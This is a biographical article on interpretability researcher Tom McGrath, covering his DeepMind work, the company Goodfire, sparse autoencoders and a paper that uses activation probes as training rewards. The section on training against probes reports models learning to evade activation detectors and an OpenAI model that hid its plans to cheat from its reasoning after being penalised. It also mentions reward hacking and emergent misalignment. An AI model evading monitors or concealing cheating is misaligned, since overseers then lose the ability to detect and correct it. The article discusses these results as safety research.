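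Accounts from DeepMind staff neither confirm the claim nor rule it out, so "founding member" is the safest wording. In a 2023 outline of their work, members of the alignment team named Mikulik as the leader on mechanistic interpretability, within a group under Rohin Shah, but this doesn't settle who started the work. Nanda later joined expecting to do research without managing anyone, and took over when the team's lead stepped down, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that he "fell in love with doing interpretability research" at DeepMind, which doesn't address whether he founded anything.

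In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features (meaningful patterns) from a large learned set. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' technical scores without learning much about how useful the autoencoders were.

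### "Safety as a Scientific Pursuit"

McGrath says he left DeepMind in late 2023, still excited about interpretability but unsure what to do with it. Longterm Wiki dates his departure to March 2024, which may instead be when he joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists in San Francisco.

His 2024 essay *Safety as a Scientific Pursuit* criticises the way many people study the dangers of AI. It contrasts a "rationalist" style, which reasons from first principles about future systems, with an "empiricist" style, which runs experiments on existing systems. McGrath favours the empiricist style, partly because of how people come to agree about dangers. Researchers who are not convinced of a danger continue with work they think is beneficial, and the safety community then concludes that they don't care about safety. McGrath thinks this conclusion is wrong about most of them.

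McGrath made the same point in undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. He argued that if one side thinks a risk justifies an indefinite pause, the other thinks the risk is very unlikely, and both believe evidence can't settle the question, they can only campaign against each other. He proposed trying harder to make the claims testable. For example, researchers could look for deception directly in AI systems' behaviour or inner workings, or ask whether clumsy, detectable deception comes before the skilful kind.

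Experiments can give a warning if dangerous behaviour first appears in a weak form, but if it doesn't, years of good results could be falsely reassuring. In his essay, McGrath grants, as an exception, that someone who believes all the serious risks lie beyond a sharp jump in ability will see experiments on today's models as a waste of time. Even then, he would look for similar jumps in current networks and study those.

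He makes a second exception for people who think that dangerous systems are close, that they know what the problems are, and that nobody has any idea how to solve them. Theory can also produce completely new approaches. He gives Eliciting Latent Knowledge, or ELK, as a good example of theoretical work. ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. On the forum he criticized attempts to solve it, writing that much of this work had not been very useful and often reinvented existing methods. McGrath also wonders in the essay if his taste for experiments might come from "a lack of imagination".

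The essay also discusses the safety implications of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In the forum comments, McGrath called open-source AI "currently beneficial" and expected it to stay so, on the margin, for a while. He worried that a regulator too heavily influenced by the big AI companies would squash open-source AI. He also did not want effective altruists to dominate a regulator. He was not one, disagreed with many of their beliefs about AI, and thought them too closely tied to the same companies.

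The person who posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where the theoretical style is common, expected the passage on open models to provoke readers most. The poster also thought the field was already moving McGrath's way, and compared his argument to the story of "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines might consume the planet. Eric Drexler, who raised that alarm, went on to study the problem and changed his mind when the evidence came in. On this reading, McGrath was asking the safety community to make sure it would also change its mind if the evidence called for it.

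McGrath joined the discussion to ask for pushback, saying he expected to find the strongest counterarguments there, but he received little. In one exchange about vocabulary, he agreed that "inductive" and "deductive" would have been better labels than the ones he had used.

The essay originally ended with a list of research ideas, which McGrath later moved to a separate page, *Research projects I'm interested in*. The most ambitious was to learn something new about protein folding from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He argued that the model very probably contains knowledge that biologists lack, and that extracting some of it with their help would show that interpretability tools can handle complicated subjects. He said he had learned at DeepMind the strategy of choosing a hard problem to force researchers to develop new techniques. The project would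 also extend the chess work to a field where people have little intuition.

McGrath also proposed a project to test whether a network can learn to evade a probe, by including the probe's results in the training objective and watching how the network's activations changed. He expected networks to succeed, but to take substantially longer to train or perform substantially worse on new data. Another idea was to include data about human preferences from the start of training, in the hope that safeguards would be harder to remove than those added at the end.

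### Starting a company

At South Park Commons, McGrath decided to make interpretability useful. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "What's it good for?" was one of the great questions about the field, and that starting a company was the best way to test the answer. He also thought the field had just become capable of more, because sparse autoencoders let researchers extract features in bulk instead of examining neurons one at a time.

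McGrath wrote up his ideas for an interpretability business. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam had similar ideas. Ho had founded RippleMatch, which uses AI in recruitment, and Balsam was its founding engineer. While adding generative AI to RippleMatch's product, Balsam had found it hard to build reliably on models whose workings nobody could see. Both men became convinced that reducing the risks of AI mattered more than their current work, and they handed in their notice within a week of each other. People in the interpretability community introduced them to McGrath.

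The three founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. Ho became chief executive, Balsam chief technology officer and McGrath chief scientist, the only one with a background in interpretability research. They set up Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They planned to build tools that would let developers see what was happening inside a model and edit its behaviour.

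On 15 August 2024, Goodfire announced $7 million in seed funding. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and South Park Commons and Menlo Ventures were among the other investors. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, also invested a very small amount, which he disclosed when he interviewed McGrath and Balsam that month.

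## Chief scientist at Goodfire, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire's early research relied on sparse autoencoders, the tool that had convinced McGrath the field was ready for a company. On 10 January 2025, Goodfire announced open-source autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Goodfire credits the announcement to McGrath, Balsam, Liv Gorton, Nam Nguyen and Myra Deng.

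### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which researchers call superposition, is that the model keeps track of more concepts than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns the activations *a* at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

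f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. In the standard version, training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises a poor copy of the activations. The second part penalises active features, so that only a few are active for each token. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Researchers fix its length, because otherwise training could lower the second penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging W₂, without reducing the number of active features. To work out what a feature represents, they look at the text that activates it most, and usually have another language model write a label. They can also add a feature's direction to the activations as the model runs, which pushes its output towards whatever the label describes.

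By March 2026 McGrath was more interested in what this picture leaves out. He gave The Cognitive Revolution the example of a model that stores numbers as positions along a helix. A feature for "about five" would be weakly active at three, more active at four, most active at five and less so at six. A set of these features covers the curve in patches, but the list of features doesn't show that they lie on one curve. Researchers also explain how a model adds two numbers by collecting traces of individual sums, such as 17 + 54, although they want an account that holds for any pair. This matters in practice because someone who wants to change how a model behaves on every day of the week gains little by adjusting it for Monday and then waiting for training data that mentions Tuesday.

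McGrath also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of unsolved questions in the field.

### Models of biology

The AlphaZero work had tried to learn something new to people from a model, and Goodfire tried to do the same in biology. It worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, on Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2's activations and compared the features with what biologists knew about genomes. Some features matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and others matched structures in the proteins that the DNA encodes. Evo 2 had learned from DNA sequences without labels for either. As in the first chess study, however, people already knew these concepts.

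A later project came closer to a new finding. Goodfire studied a model from the company Prima Mente that predicts Alzheimer's diagnoses from cell-free DNA, meaning fragments of DNA found outside cells, for example in blood. Goodfire found that the model was basing its predictions on the length of the fragments. Biologists can now test whether fragment length is linked to the disease, but the finding doesn't establish that by itself, since a model can use anything that correlates with a diagnosis in its data. McGrath credits this work to Balsam's team.

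### Intentional design

Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A funding round in April 2025 and a Series B on 5 February 2026. The Series B raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The day it announced the Series B, the company also published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, about using interpretability to guide what a model learns during training.

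Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath compares this to open-loop control, in which nothing measures the result while the process is running. A thermostat is a closed-loop system because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating in response. He wants developers to use interpretability to take measurements during training, so that they can correct a run before it ends.

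His example is a model training on arithmetic answers written in pirate speech. It gets better at arithmetic, and it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, McGrath uses the gradient, the quantity that training computes at each step to work out how to reduce the model's error. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, he calculates

effect on feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ(dᵢ · g)

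where fᵢ is the strength of the feature at a token, dᵢ is its direction and *g* is the gradient in the residual stream. Features with large values are the ones this piece of text would change most. Together with their labels, they form a readable list of what the model is about to learn. Besides arithmetic and pirate speech, the list in McGrath's example includes encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which are accidents of that particular text.

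A user could then ask for the model to learn the arithmetic without learning to talk like a pirate. In the longer run, McGrath imagines a language model going through such a list for every training example and using a set of written principles to decide what to keep. He stresses that nobody would write the network by hand. To argue for the approach, he draws on work by Owain Evans's group on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples made models behave badly in general. It would help to see such side effects in the gradient if they are hard to foresee from the data.

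Acting on the list is the hard part. McGrath says the obvious method, subtracting the pirate direction from the gradient, works very poorly. Training on the text still rewards pirate speech, and many parts of the model can produce it, so if the subtraction happens halfway through the model, later layers learn pirate speech instead. This resembles the Hydra effect, although here the compensation comes from further training.

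McGrath draws from this the principle of "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. Blocking a change that the data favours will fail sooner or later, so developers should alter what the training favours. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he admired "inoculation prompting", a technique from other researchers, for doing this. A model that is rewarded for exploiting flaws in its training tasks when its instructions forbid it may learn to disregard instructions more generally. With inoculation prompting, the instructions permit the exploits, so the same behaviour teaches the model much less about disobedience. The technique is still open-loop, because every example gets the same instruction whether or not it's relevant.

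In his Goodfire essay, McGrath writes that algorithms for choosing from the list exist, but he doesn't describe the company's own. He adds that Goodfire's techniques so far work mostly on relatively simple behaviours. In the interview he admitted to being "more cagey" than he was comfortable with as a scientist, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that Goodfire could back out if a technique turned out to be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to judge the programme mainly by the one method Goodfire has described in detail.

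### Turning a probe into a reward

That method appears in *Features as Rewards*, a February 2026 paper by Aaditya Vikram Prasad, Connor Watts and colleagues. Prasad and Watts contributed equally as first authors, and McGrath is the sixth of seven authors. The paper uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to score higher. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Checking a long factual answer for hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, takes far more work.

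Prasad and colleagues started from evidence that models often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when what they say is false. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. The team then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. Each probe combines activations from many tokens, which makes it more complex than the linear probes in the chess study.

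The system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the individual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. When that probability is high enough, the system asks the model, in a separate exchange, to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A further probe estimates the probability that the response has dealt with the error. Withdrawals and corrections have separate probes, because a correction also has to supply a true replacement.
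4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

The reward for each response is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's estimate

The original Gemma scores the first two by reading the text. Because the three scores are multiplied together, a response that scores well on the probe but is unreadable or off topic gets little reward. The team also steered the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 withdrawals, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise have done little else.

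The headline 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations is for the whole system, which keeps the probes running while the model answers and chooses the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Of the 58 false claims eliminated for every 100 the original model made, training the model accounts for only ten. Another 13 disappear because the model withdraws or corrects them, and the other 35 because the system inserts the repairs into the answer while the model is still writing it. According to McGrath, inserting the repairs helps because a repaired error no longer leads to further errors, and because having its corrections in the text makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer.

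The baselines also help separate the effect of training from that of the probes. When the researchers left the repairs out of the running text, the trained system still cut hallucinations by 31 per cent. The original Gemma achieved a similar reduction without reinforcement learning when the researchers used the same probes and inserted its repairs into the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using probes to monitor a model as it runs, which is an established technique, and less from the new idea of using them as a reward.

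The evidence for the probes themselves is stronger. In one comparison, the team drew 256 possible repairs for each error from the untrained model and used either the probes or Gemma's own 1-to-10 grades to choose the best. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of a repair that its grades don't reflect. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemma check everything would have cost an estimated $344,064, about 90 times as much.

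Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had merely become evasive. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, though inserting repairs into the text lowered the figure to 59.1. On ten standard benchmarks, its score fell by two points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and changed by a point or less on the other nine. The probes caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of these, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly withdrew 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. In rare cases, repeated repairs made an answer break down into nonsense.

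Gemini supplied both the labels used to train the probes and the scores in the final evaluation. If it systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation would not reveal it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### The dispute over training on probes

The main objection to this approach is that it may ruin the probe. A probe is useful for checking a model partly because training has not pushed the model to evade it. Once the probe's output counts towards the reward, the model can score well either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the probe doesn't detect. The second outcome is worse than having no probe, because developers would see good readings from a model that still misbehaves.

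Nathan Labenz raised two earlier results when he interviewed McGrath. Luke Bailey, Erik Jenner, Scott Emmons and colleagues had found that models can learn to evade detectors that read their activations. OpenAI had penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a task. The cheating fell at first but then returned, and the model no longer mentioned its plans to cheat in its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". McGrath had predicted in his earlier list of research projects that networks would learn to evade a probe used in training.

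McGrath agrees with the critics about the simplest version, in which the gradient passes through the probe into the model. The gradient then contains detailed information about how to change the activations to evade the probe, and the model does so almost at once. In *Features as Rewards*, the reward probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. Training can't change those activations directly. The new model gets only a score for each response, so to fool the probe it would have to find, by chance, wording that misleads the frozen copy. McGrath claims that learning to make good repairs was easier than fooling the probe in this case.

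The results give McGrath some support. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, which would be surprising if the model had learned to hide its errors. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the team never saw the reward signal fail. When they trained for too long, the model's text became incoherent first, and they stopped. He also pointed to a study by the safety organisation FAR AI, published days later, which found evasion in some set-ups. As he described the study, training avoids evasion only if the probe is accurate and the gradient does not pass through it.

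These results cover one model, one kind of error and a limited amount of training, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change them. Hallucination is also relatively easy to check, because Gemini can look up the facts and show whether the probe is still right. There may be no such outside check for deception, and Balsam said in the interview that he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive.

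A related objection is that interpretability tools used in training may no longer provide an independent check on the finished model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed keeping interpretability as a "test set" to provide such a check. In his Goodfire essay, McGrath suggests using different tools for training and auditing. Training requires tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A final audit can use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length or models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He concedes that tools relying on the same assumptions could all fail together, and that his proposal is still hypothetical.

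McGrath doesn't think anyone should use intentional design on a frontier model yet. His first condition would be evidence that it doesn't make other people's audits less effective. He suggested testing this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

### OpenAI and the field in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company. While staff tried to understand why, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A price of more than $5 billion would be at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more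 valuable in other ways.

A second article, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most individual neurons are understandable, which challenges a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. McGrath had criticized them in March for a different reason, that they break up continuous structures into separate features.

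On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of the models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. This work is close to the measuring half of McGrath's closed loop. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

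Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the arrangements are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

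Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the extra help with interpretability, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He wrote that Goodfire's part looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The description of the work supports this, since the team's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a supplier than to an outside auditor. The work may still make models safer, but it gives the public less reason to rely on Goodfire as an independent check.

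In December, Anthropic's interpretability team moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. McGrath's February essay had taken a position between the two aims. He wrote that developers could already shape broad traits such as caution or verbosity without a complete account of a model, but that designing its internal circuits would require understanding them, which researchers were only beginning to do.
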